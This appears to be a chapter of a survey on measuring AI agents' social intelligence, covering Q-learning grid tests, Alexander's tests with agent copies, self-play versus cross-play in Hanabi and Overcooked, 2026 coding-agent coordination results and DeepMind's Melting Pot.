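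### Whether the learning agents had a social problem

The learning agents may have struggled against rivals because the extra agents made the tables too large to fill in. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues favour this explanation over a lack of social ability.

Good and Evil never share a cell, so they can occupy the nine cells in 72 ways. Each further agent multiplies the number of arrangements by nine. Some of these arrangements may never occur, so the counts in the table are upper limits. The rewards in the table are those Q-learning received in the solitary and competitive tests.

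| Agents present | Possible arrangements | Steps | Q-learning's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 648 | 10,000 | approaching 0.5 |
| All six agents | about 38 million | 10,000 | about the same as random play |
| Three learning agents and the random agent | about 472,000 | 10,000 | below 0.02 |
| Three learning agents | about 52,000 | 100,000 | almost 0.2 |

Q-learning had time to encounter each arrangement about 15 times on average when it was alone, but it could encounter less than 0.03% of the arrangements when all six agents were present.

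The runs with fewer agents support this explanation. The learning agents did not recover once the oracle and the follower were gone, although they should have if strong rivals had been the cause. The random agent was enough to keep their rewards low, even though it has no plans or habits to anticipate. Insa Cabrera (2016), retelling the experiment in the thesis *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, writes that the learning agents "cannot learn that random agents are just noise". The follower, which learns nothing and obeys one simple rule, still collected plenty of reward in the same crowded world.

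The evidence has gaps, however. The final run removed the random agent and also lasted ten times as long, so it is unclear which change helped. Part of the fall is arithmetic, since six agents sharing a limited supply of reward equally could average at most about 0.17 each. Each learning agent also had partners that were learning, so what it learned about them could soon be out of date. The experiment can't separate this social difficulty from the effect of table size.

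A learning agent whose table omits the other agents would be a useful control. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues used such agents in a related grid test in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*. Their Q-learning and SARSA agents recorded only their own position and the current step number. In the smallest grids, a lone Q-learning agent averaged 0.25, while members of a group of ten averaged 0.40. The corresponding averages for SARSA were 0.27 and 0.45.

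So other agents don't necessarily hurt a learning agent when the table stays the same size. But the agents in each group also shared one table and pooled their experience, which gave them a large advantage over a lone agent. They trained before the test instead of during it, and one agent's reward didn't reduce another's. The comparison fits the explanation based on table size but doesn't prove it.

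Table size probably accounts for most of the collapse, which complicates certification because a first level with such agents would mostly sort them by how well they cope with extra information. The oracle would get the best certificate, even though it ignores every agent except Good.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues are more hopeful. Because even dull partners made the test much harder, they conclude that the Darwin–Wallace distribution might advance a lot in a single generation, and that testers might be able to measure social intelligence with partners less able than the focal agent. This holds only if the added difficulty is social. They also expected that humans would manage in these worlds while the learning agents did very badly, so the test would finally distinguish them, but they hadn't tried it.

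The size of the collapse is now mainly of historical interest. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues noted that they hadn't tested learning methods that estimate the values of unfamiliar states from similar ones. Most agents now do this with neural networks instead of using tables. The problem of interpretation remains, because adding partners to a test always gives the focal agent more to track.

### Properties that partners should give a test

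To distinguish social difficulty from other kinds, a tester needs to say what makes a test social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo tried to do this in the paper where they define social intelligence. They treat the agents under evaluation and the partner agents as two sets, which may be identical.

Putting two agents in one environment isn't enough. Imagine that each has to find its way out of its own maze, and that both receive the average of their two rewards. Each agent's reward depends on how the other does, yet neither can affect or even notice what the other is doing. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore measure several properties separately:

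| Property | What the tester compares |
|---|---|
| Action dependency | The focal agent's actions with different line-ups of partners |
| Reward dependency | The focal agent's average reward with different line-ups |
| Anticipation | The focal agent's reward with a particular partner and with a random one |
| Discrimination | The rewards of two focal agents with the same line-up |
| Grading | The results of three focal agents playing one another in pairs |

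The formula for action dependency is typical:

AD(π) = Σ w(L) · w(L′) · Δ(L, L′) / Σ w(L) · w(L′)

Both sums run over all pairs of different line-ups, L and L′, and w is the weight the tester gives to each line-up. In the simplest version, Δ is 1 if the focal agent π acts differently with the two line-ups and 0 if it acts the same. If all line-ups have equal weight, a value of 0.7 means 70% of the pairs lead to different behaviour. Reward dependency uses the same formula with average rewards in place of actions. In the two-maze example, action dependency is zero but reward dependency may be high.

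Anticipation is harder to capture, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo admit. Their approximation for opponents is

½ · [R(π, partner) − R(π, random agent)]

The idea is that nobody can predict a random agent, so if π does better against another opponent than against a random one, this suggests that π has predicted what that opponent would do. For teammates, the comparison is between what two agents earn together and what each earns alongside a random agent.

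Grading measures how consistently results order the agents, as the share of agent trios that can be put in order. A trio has no order if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The strict version of the measure excludes ties, and a looser one allows them.

In *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015) discuss the qualities that any psychological test needs, including *validity*, which means that the test measures all of the intended ability and nothing else. If the partners are too few or too alike, an agent that specializes in them can do well without being able to handle any others. The paper recommends mixing random agents, agents with fixed policies, learning agents, humans, and agents of both low and high social intelligence. A test also loses validity if it requires unrelated abilities, such as managing a huge table.

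*Reliability* is how close the measured score comes to the true one. They define the test error as the average of (measured score − true score)² over repeated tests. This error is the sum of a squared bias, which points to poor sampling of the episodes, and a variance, which usually means that the episodes were too few or too short. Reliability is then e^(−error), so a test with no error has a reliability of 1.

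*Efficiency* is reliability divided by the time the test takes. Partners lower it when they are so strong or so weak that nothing the focal agent does makes a difference, because the tester learns nothing from those steps.

Even a perfectly reliable score still depends on the chosen partners and their weights.

### Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1.

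Suppose all the partners choose at random. The coins then match half the time whatever the focal agent does, so its expected reward is zero however capable it is. Discrimination is therefore zero, and so is reward dependency.

If one partner always plays heads and another always plays tails, an agent that copies its partner's last move behaves differently with each, so its action dependency is 1. An agent that always plays heads does the same thing with everyone, so its action dependency is 0. This is true whichever partners are chosen, because partners can give a focal agent a reason to respond to them but can't make it respond.

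The prisoner's dilemma does better than matching pennies on reward dependency. If one partner always cooperates and the other always defects, every possible focal agent earns at least 3 points a round with the first and at most 1 with the second. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo found no choice of partners in matching pennies that guarantees such a difference for every agent.

Discrimination also depends on the partners, though less obviously. Always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate can serve as the focal agents, again with ten rounds. If always-defect is the only partner, they score 10, 9 and 0, so every pair of scores differs. If tit-for-tat is the only partner, they score 14, 30 and 30, so the test can't distinguish tit-for-tat from always-cooperate. By this count, always-defect discriminates perfectly as a partner, although it separates always-defect from tit-for-tat by only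 one point. Axelrod's nice programs were just as hard to tell apart by their scores against one another.

In a two-player game, grading doesn't depend on the set of partners at all, because the focal agents play one another. Always-defect beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9 and always-cooperate by 50 to 0, while the other two tie at 30. If ties count, these three agents have a perfectly consistent order, with always-defect on top. A rating based on wins would give the same order, with the same drawback. A high value for grading shows only that the order is consistent.

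The anticipation formula can also mislead. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rescale the payoffs so that a player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 1/3 for mutual cooperation, −1/3 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector. Over a long match, always-defect averages 1 with always-cooperate and 1/3 with a random agent, so its benefit from anticipation is ½ × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. Tit-for-tat averages at most 1/3 with any partner and 0 with a random agent, so its benefit is 1/6. Always-defect scores higher even though it ignores its partner, because the formula rewards an agent for meeting a partner that is easy to exploit, whether or not the agent anticipated the partner's behaviour.

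Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma are efficient because every move has immediate consequences, but Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo don't consider either game a valid test of social intelligence on its own. Matching pennies involves pure competition, and a program written only for that game may beat humans at it. The prisoner's dilemma has no teams, and some simple strategies can hold any opponent to a poor score, however intelligent it is. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo don't consider Pac-Man, robot football or a pursuit game valid on its own either, for different reasons. Football, for instance, also tests how well a player predicts the motion of a ball.

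In all five games, a bad choice of partners can reduce both action and reward dependency to zero. This happens whenever all the partners behave identically. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call a good choice "crucial" and suggest starting each evaluation with partners that aren't too smart, then moving to more capable ones as the focal agent's level becomes clearer. A single set of partners would be enough if its more successful agents gradually became more likely to appear, much as in the Darwin–Wallace distribution. Two focal agents would then often face different partners, so the tester would need to know how much harder one agent's partners were than the other's before comparing the two agents' scores.

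## Testing an agent with copies of itself

With certification, the organiser still has to find capable agents for each new level. *Extended subdomains* (Alexander, 2022) proposes a test that needs no other agents. The test produces the partners by running the code of the agent being evaluated, so even a very short test can include a partner as capable as that agent.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had described the difficulty that simple environments almost never contain intelligent agents. Alexander argued that this difficulty affects any collection of simple tests. For example, a test might measure how well an image classifier learns to predict another classifier's labels. This is arguably a social task, but a full description of the test has to include the other classifier.

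### A test that can call the agent's code

Alexander calls a set of AI programs, together with the tests they can take, a *subdomain*, and writes it as

D = (A, U_A, T, U_T, L)

A is the set of agents and T is the set of tests. U_A and U_T are the programming languages for writing agents and tests, respectively. L(a, t, n) measures how well agent a does on test t at step n, such as by the reward it receives at that step.

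The *extended subdomain*, D′, has the same agents but a richer language for tests. The new language includes an *oracle*, a command that returns what the agent under test would do in response to any input. If t is a test that uses the oracle, t_a is the ordinary test that results from putting agent a's code in the oracle's place. The extended tests are all the programs t for which t_a is a valid ordinary test, whichever agent a is. Performance carries over directly:

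L′(a, t, n) = L(a, t_a, n)

An agent built for ordinary tests can therefore take extended ones unchanged. People can't take extended tests because nobody can supply an oracle for a human being. Alexander points out that even a perfect genetic clone wouldn't work as one, since people's actions also depend on a lifetime of learning.

Now suppose a designer has a procedure F that turns any agent a into an ordinary test F(a). In Alexander's example, F(a) is a game of "Super Breakout" with a as the player's partner. This gives a different test for every possible partner, and each test is roughly as long as the game plus the partner's code. The *deparametrization theorem* states that one extended test, F*, can replace them all when the partner is a copy of the focal agent. F* is about as long as F, and for every agent a and step n,

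L′(a, F*, n) = L(a, F(a), n)

The theorem requires scores to depend only on what programs compute, not on how they are written. A score that included running time would violate this condition.

To prove this, let F* be the program that takes an input X and runs F(oracle) on it. Replacing the oracle with a's code gives F*_a, which runs F(a) on X and so computes the same function as F(a). By definition, T contains every program that computes the same function as one of its members, so F*_a is a valid ordinary test and F* is a valid extended test. The definition of L′ then gives L′(a, F*, n) = L(a, F*_a, n), which equals L(a, F(a), n) because F*_a and F(a) compute the same function.

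The oracle removes most of the penalty that a measure like Legg and Hutter's puts on environments that contain other agents. A competent partner that would have added 200 bits to the length of a test now adds only the few instructions needed to call it, because the partner's own code no longer counts.

A drawback of testing agents with copies of themselves is that each agent gets a different partner. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate get the same score with their copies, although tit-for-tat does better against always-defect. A test with copies can't detect this difference because neither program meets a partner that defects.

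Many tests that call the agent's code aren't social. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which a button appears on a quarter of the turns. The agent gains 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, it loses 1 point if it would have pushed a button had there been one, and gains 1 if it would not have. Pushing every button averages −0.5 points a turn and never pushing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps. The environment is meant to measure self-reflection, and the agent has nobody to interact with in it. In the paper on extended subdomains, Alexander admits not knowing how to tell social environments from the rest.

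### Rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice

Alexander's worked example is a short Python program in which the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself. At the start, the program creates a new copy of the agent and shows "paper" to both players as their first observation. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses a move after seeing the copy's previous move.
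2. The copy chooses a move after seeing the agent's previous move.
3. The program works out the agent's reward and gives the copy the opposite reward.
4. The program trains the copy on what it saw, what it did, the reward and what it sees next. It then repeats the same training step.
5. The agent receives its reward, sees the copy's move and trains once, as usual.

Without the repeated training step, the test would measure nothing. Rock-paper-scissors treats both players alike, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so any agent's expected score against an exact copy is zero, whether the agent is brilliant or always plays rock. Likewise, every chess program's expected score against itself is 50% if the copies take turns playing White.

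Repeating the step breaks the symmetry, but a higher score then doesn't have to mean a more capable agent. A simple learning agent might shift its estimate of a move's value 10% of the way towards each new result. Two updates on the same result shift the estimate 19% of the way, so the copy learns almost twice as fast as the focal agent. The focal agent loses if faster learning helps and wins if it makes the copy overreact to single results, while an agent that never learns averages zero.

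Alexander offers the program as an illustration and imagines larger tests with communities of copies, each trained differently. These tests require faithful copies. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues require that two copies with the same training act identically within one run of the program. An agent that stores what it learns in a shared file would fail this requirement, because training one copy would change the others.

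### Whether the 2011 proposal needs to generate its agents

Alexander considered Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' proposal beautiful but impractical. If the tester generates partners at random, it is extremely unlikely that any of them will be intelligent. Finding a method that often generates intelligent partners would be almost as hard as creating general AI, so a test that depends on such a method would be little help to people still trying to create general AI.

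This is a good objection to the Darwin–Wallace distribution, which starts with random programs, but it doesn't apply to the practical version. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't specify who makes the first generation of agents, but the procedure doesn't require the organiser to generate them, so an organiser could invite submissions, as Axelrod did.

Part of the objection still holds, however. A pool of existing agents can't contain a partner better than the best one anybody has built, so the first agent to surpass all the others would have only weaker partners, whereas a copy would be exactly at its level. This matters because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hoped their procedure would work far beyond human intelligence.

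For particular games, generating competent partners has also become much easier since 2022. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents up to two hours to write a program to play a cooperative game. The agent based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several partners to test its own program with. But Alexander's point was about partners with general intelligence, and generating even these game-specific partners required a highly capable AI to exist first.

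### Whether a copy is a social partner

One objection to Alexander's proposal is that playing with a copy of oneself isn't social. Much of dealing with others is working out what they know, want and expect when it differs from what one would know, want or expect in their place. An agent playing with its copy can assume there is no difference.

Alexander replies that an AI's behaviour depends on its training as well as its code. A test could have the agent play chess against a copy that has been through 50 years of random experience, and the agent might not recognise it as a copy. Alexander adds that testing with copies is fair to very different kinds of mind. It would be arbitrary to judge a Martian by how well it raises a human baby, but reasonable to judge humans and Martians by how well each raises a baby of its own kind.

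The reply works only for agents that change with training. Tit-for-tat, for example, is the same after 50 years of random experience. For agents that learn, the tester has to choose each copy's training, which brings back some of the designer's influence that the proposal was meant to avoid. Alexander also didn't measure how far copies diverge.

Research on cooperative games provides that measurement. A learning program usually makes random choices during training, and a number called the *seed* determines them. Researchers often train the same program several times with different seeds. They pair each trained agent with an exact copy to get its self-play score, and with agents from other seeds to get a cross-play score. Both kinds of partner are copies in Alexander's sense, since they run the same code, but the two scores can differ greatly.

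### How private conventions form

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers.

Agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay a full point, and they score 1.0 in self-play. Which of the nine they settle on is a matter of luck, so two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one that stands out. If every agent chose it, they would average 0.9 both with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs, but an agent that maximises its self-play score will never choose it.

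Hanabi is a card game with the same problem on a much larger scale. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens and uses one for each hint. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The team gets one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but loses a life for each card played out of order. Under the published rules, a team that loses three lives scores zero.

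*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards. Good players therefore have to make hints mean more than their literal content.

Such meanings can begin by accident during training. An agent that is still hinting more or less at random might hint blue just before its partner plays its newest card and scores. Training then makes the agent a little more likely to give that hint when the newest card is playable, and the partner a little more likely to play that card after a blue hint. Each habit increases the reward for the other, until both are fixed. In another run, the hint might be red, or the response might be to discard instead of play. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another agent trained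 by the same method took it to mean "play your second card".

Training against copies is less of a problem in chess and Go. As Bard and colleagues explain, a player in a two-player game of pure competition can take its part from any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) and still be sure of the same minimum result. Training against copies can therefore produce an excellent chess player that doesn't rely on a private understanding between the copies. In a cooperative game, two players can fail completely if they follow different strategies, even when both strategies are excellent.

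### Hanabi scores with copies, strangers and people

Bard and colleagues tested this with ten agents trained separately by one method and an eleventh trained by another. In two-player games, each of the 11 scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Their scores dropped sharply when they played with one another, and some scored almost nothing with any other agent. They also paired some of the agents with SmartBot, a program written by hand on the assumption that its partner follows the same rules it does. SmartBot crashed in every game because the trained agents made moves that violated this assumption.

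Hu and colleagues then looked for a training method that would produce fewer private conventions. Their method, *other-play*, shows each agent the colours under its own random relabelling, so one agent's blue may be its partner's red. A habit that depends on a particular colour no longer helps. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of the two players' policies, whereas other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all 120 relabellings φ of the five colours. They added other-play to SAD, an existing self-play method, and also tried training agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable. They trained 12 agents with each combination of methods, varying the seed and the network size.

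| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are within 0.2 points of one another, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Other-play doesn't prevent every private convention, because some don't depend on which colour is which. For example, one agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

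Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The published rules score those games as zero, so under them the averages could have been at most 13.75 and 3.75.

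The self-play bot was unusually compatible. It scored 23.99 with its copy and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. With human partners, it scored another 12 points lower. Some of that drop may be due to the human players, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Their skill can't explain the gap between the two bots, because the same people played with both and the bots faced the same decks. A bot trained this way has learned to collaborate with its "identical twin", as *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes it, which is a different task from collaborating with people.

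### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Agents can score low in cross-play because they are easily confused, even when their conventions don't conflict. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) turned the video game Overcooked into a test of cooperation in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. They trained some agents by self-play and others to work with a model of human behaviour. When Gessler, Ellis and colleagues played with these agents for *OvercookedV2* (2025), leaving plates on several counters could make an agent stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down.

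Gessler and colleagues suspected that the agents were simply in situations they had never seen, and used a small game to show how this can happen. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each with two light bulbs. The button's odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and its even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can name the animal from the bulb whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on a button. Bobs trained by self-play still failed with other Alices, because they had never seen the bulbs for the other buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

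To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the usual way and another ten that began each episode partway through a game, in a situation taken from earlier games between members of the group. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself. In the Counter Circuit layout, the usual training gave 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play, while the varied starts gave 184 and 140. The gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8 in a second layout and from 118 to 71 in a third.

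Most of the gap in the first two of these layouts therefore came from unfamiliar situations. The improvement is probably somewhat larger than it would be with a completely new partner, because the extra situations came from games between the same agents that later met in cross-play, and a new partner might have created different ones.

In the simplest layout, agents trained the usual way scored 259 points in self-play and 257 in cross-play. But human players could stop Carroll's agents from making progress in the same layout. The comparison is loose because the two groups of agents were different, but it suggests that agents from other seeds can be too similar to reveal a weakness that a person finds at once.

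OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' new version, makes coordination matter more. The cooks can see only part of the kitchen, and often only one of them can see which recipe to make. In some layouts, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but pressing it loses points. Agents trained by self-play avoid the penalty with a private signal, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A stranger doesn't understand the signal, and delivering the wrong dish loses points. Like the 0.9 lever, the button is a slightly worse choice with a copy and a far better one with anyone else.

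### Coding agents in 2026

In 2025, none of the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tried came close to solving OvercookedV2. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results from general-purpose AI models. They gave coding agents the rules of a game and asked them to write a program that would cooperate well with independently written partners. The agents could test their programs only in self-play and had no internet access. Chirra and colleagues ran each agent six times, with differently worded instructions, and paired the resulting programs. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores for one layout of each type.

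| OvercookedV2 layout | Ordinary self-play training | Best cross-play score of the four 2025 methods | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cook can pay to show the recipe | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Cooks must agree on signals during the game | 145 / −81 | 6 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Cooks must infer the recipe from each other's actions | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |

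In the first layout, agents trained with ordinary self-play have the highest self-play score and by far the lowest cross-play score. Choosing an agent by its self-play score would therefore select the one that works worst with unfamiliar partners.

Programs by different AI models also worked well together, and pairings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest. Shared knowledge from training on similar text may have helped the models. They might have read about these layouts, although GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six, and no model could reconstruct one exactly. The programs also cooperated well in two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. Earlier in 2026, other researchers using older models had found that programs written by language models coordinated poorly even in simple tasks.

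Chirra and colleagues got a more complete picture from Hanabi, because they could add partners that play like people. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Tin Dizdarević and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies frozen bots trained on more than 147,000 games between humans, so researchers don't have to recruit people. The other partner, Will-Hanabi, is a scripted bot that follows conventions popular with human players. All the scores below are for two-player games in which a team that loses all its lives gets zero.

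| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play within the method | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play training with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
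| Claude Fable 5.1, told the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning restricts how an agent may interpret its partner's past actions, to discourage private meanings. The hybrid is a neural network trained by self-play and also rewarded for choosing the same moves as a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after reading the human conventions.

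Two-player self-play scores for language models in Hanabi have risen quickly. Chirra and colleagues cite 13.33 from a 2025 paper and 17.5 from a 2026 paper, both using software designed for such games, compared with 21.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol using an ordinary coding tool. But of the four models they tested without explaining the conventions, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in self-play and last with every other kind of partner. Its six programs varied a lot, so its exact scores with the bots are uncertain.

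Cross-play between seeds can also be misleading. The agents trained with extra randomness lost almost no points with partners from other seeds but lost about half their points with the bots trained on human games, because the agents had all arrived at compatible conventions that nobody else used.

This seems to conflict with a more reassuring result. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used other-play to train agents for Yokai, a cooperative card game that relies on memory. They varied details of the code that independent programmers might well choose differently. Agents from the same version of the code averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. In this game, testing across seeds was enough to predict how well agents with different code would play together, but all the agents had trained by the same method. The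 two results are compatible if agents from different seeds are good substitutes only for partners that share their training method.

No people played with the coding agents, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in the real world.

### What a self-play score can and cannot show

Self-play is practical because the tester needs no pool of other agents, and an agent's score stays the same whichever other agents enter the test. In a purely cooperative game, a high score also proves that the agent understands the rules and has found at least one way to succeed. Wolski and colleagues used self-play to check this, discarding 11 of their 22 versions for scoring below 5 points before they compared the rest.

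A low score is harder to interpret. In the OvercookedV2 layout where a cook can give up points to show the recipe, one of the 2025 methods trained agents with a varied population of partners. These agents scored 64 in self-play and 46 with strangers. Agents trained with their own copies scored more than twice as much in self-play but −55 with strangers. An agent can also score higher with a different partner than with its own copy. Will-Hanabi scores 21.05 with its own copy and 21.97 with the hybrid, which is a better player.

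A self-play score is less informative when agents are told to maximise it. Chirra and colleagues also told coding agents to maximise their self-play scores instead of cooperation with strangers. More capable models then got higher self-play scores, but the gap between self-play and cross-play widened, because these models were better at inventing conventions that only a copy would follow.

When the players' interests conflict, an agent can do well in self-play simply by recognising itself. For example, a prisoner's dilemma program might cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, then cooperate from then on if its partner did the same and always defect otherwise. Over ten rounds with its copy, it scores 28, nearly as much as tit-for-tat scores with its own copy. Against tit-for-tat, it scores 16 and tit-for-tat scores 11. The Southampton teams won Axelrod's anniversary tournament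 with a more elaborate form of this strategy. Some leagues leave out matches between copies.

Sometimes, though, an agent will work with its own copies once deployed, as when a company runs a team of identical agents. A self-play score then measures what the company needs to know, as long as no outsiders join the team. Melting Pot's resident mode tests what happens when a few do, by placing a minority of other agents among copies of the focal agent.

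## Melting Pot, where separately trained agents fill the test

Copies of an agent are easy to obtain as test partners, but testing with them doesn't show how the agent copes with strangers. Melting Pot, a suite of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, places agents with unfamiliar partners, which its designers trained with machine learning and froze before any testing began.

The idea grew out of a complaint about how slowly researchers can write new environments. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, called this the "problem problem". They argued that an AI system's abilities are limited by what its environments require, and that building more environments is as laborious as designing video games. As an example, they imagined Go with only one player, who tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black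 stones. The best solution is to line the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes it a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

The second player matters because each change in one player's strategy gives the other a new problem that nobody had to write. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues didn't expect this to produce new problems forever. In games like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same few strategies endlessly, and a program that forgets its old strategies may lose to them again later.

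Two years later, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) extended that argument from training to testing in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. If new partners make a new problem, a designer can get several tests out of one game by changing the other agents in it. They made about 85 tests from 21 games this way.

### Substrate + background population = scenario

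In Melting Pot, a *background population* is a set of frozen partners, called bots. A *scenario* is a substrate with a background population added. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but not in the scenarios, so the agents face bots they haven't trained with. The agents can't learn during the test.

Melting Pot evaluates training algorithms, not single agents. An algorithm typically trains one agent for each seat in the game, and the tester then fills the focal seats by drawing from this group at random. If there are m focal players and Rᵢ is the total reward of player i, the score is

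score = (1/m) · Σ Rᵢ

with the sum running over the focal players only. What happens to the bots doesn't count.

Leibo and colleagues explain the need for different mixtures with the example of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In *resident mode*, focal players outnumber the bots, and the scenario usually tests whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar bots present. In *visitor mode*, the bots outnumber the focal players, who often have to recognise and follow the bots' conventions. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each. In another test, called universalisation, copies of a single agent fill every player slot.

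### How much the designers decided

A designer decided how each bot should behave, then chose which events to reward from those the substrate reports, such as a player eating an apple or zapping someone with a beam. In Capture the Flag, for example, bots received 1 point for zapping an opponent and 25 for capturing the flag. Learning from such rewards is much easier than learning from screen pixels and the game's own reward, as the focal agents must.

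Some behaviour was too complicated to train with a single reward, so the designers built "puppets", networks trained to pursue whichever of several goals they are given. A short handwritten program selects the goal during the game using if-then rules. A puppet is therefore partly a scripted partner, because it learns to walk and aim through training but follows the script for its social decisions.

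The designers could even imitate abilities that no agent had. In one game, rooms full of apples have two entrances, so a player needs a partner it can trust to guard the other one. Learning agents were bad at this, so the designers penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The resulting bots guard one entrance and eat only the apples on their own side, which makes them dependable partners for a focal agent even though they have learned only to avoid the line.

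Before accepting a bot, the designers ran 10 to 30 episodes with other bots to check that it did what they had trained it to do. Training the bots saved the designers from programming every movement, but they still chose most of the bots' social behavior. In one exception, a version of the game of chicken, some bots trained on the ordinary reward alongside specialists in aggressive or peaceful play and learned by themselves to look for peaceful players and take advantage of them.

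### Five agents and two suspicious reciprocators

Clean Up is a game for seven players, who get 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, and they stop growing when it is too polluted. Cleaning the river earns no points, and a player has to leave the orchard to do it.

In one resident-mode scenario, five focal players share the game with two bots. Each bot cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning, and otherwise it looks for apples. If two focal players go to the river, both bots join them. One focal player can then go back to the orchard, because each bot is still cleaning alongside two others, the second bot and the remaining focal player. If the remaining focal player leaves too, each bot has only one other cleaner and stops. Two focal players must then return to the river to restart the bots.

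The table gives the average reward per focal player in several Clean Up tests. Leibo and colleagues used V-MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an ordinary agent and a "prosocial" one that received the group's average reward. To get a rough upper limit on the reward, they also trained an *exploiter* in the test scenario itself, which ordinary entrants may not do.

| Players in Clean Up | V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
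|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 | – |
| Five focal agents, two suspicious reciprocators | 81.8 | 271.7 | 256.1 |
| Four focal agents, three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Three focal agents, four bots that nearly always clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |

Ordinary V-MPO agents earned nothing when they played together, since no apples grow unless somebody cleans. They did better with the reciprocator bots, but so did agents that acted at random, which averaged 42.0 with the bots and 0.1 without them. Much of the ordinary agents' score with the bots therefore comes from the bots' cleaning.

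The prosocial agents had learned to divide the labour, which worked well when the whole group was present and badly when all seven players were copies of the same agent. The group's score therefore did not show how much each agent relied on the others. Testing each agent only with exact copies of itself would have missed most of what the group could do.

### Which algorithms made the bots and which took the test

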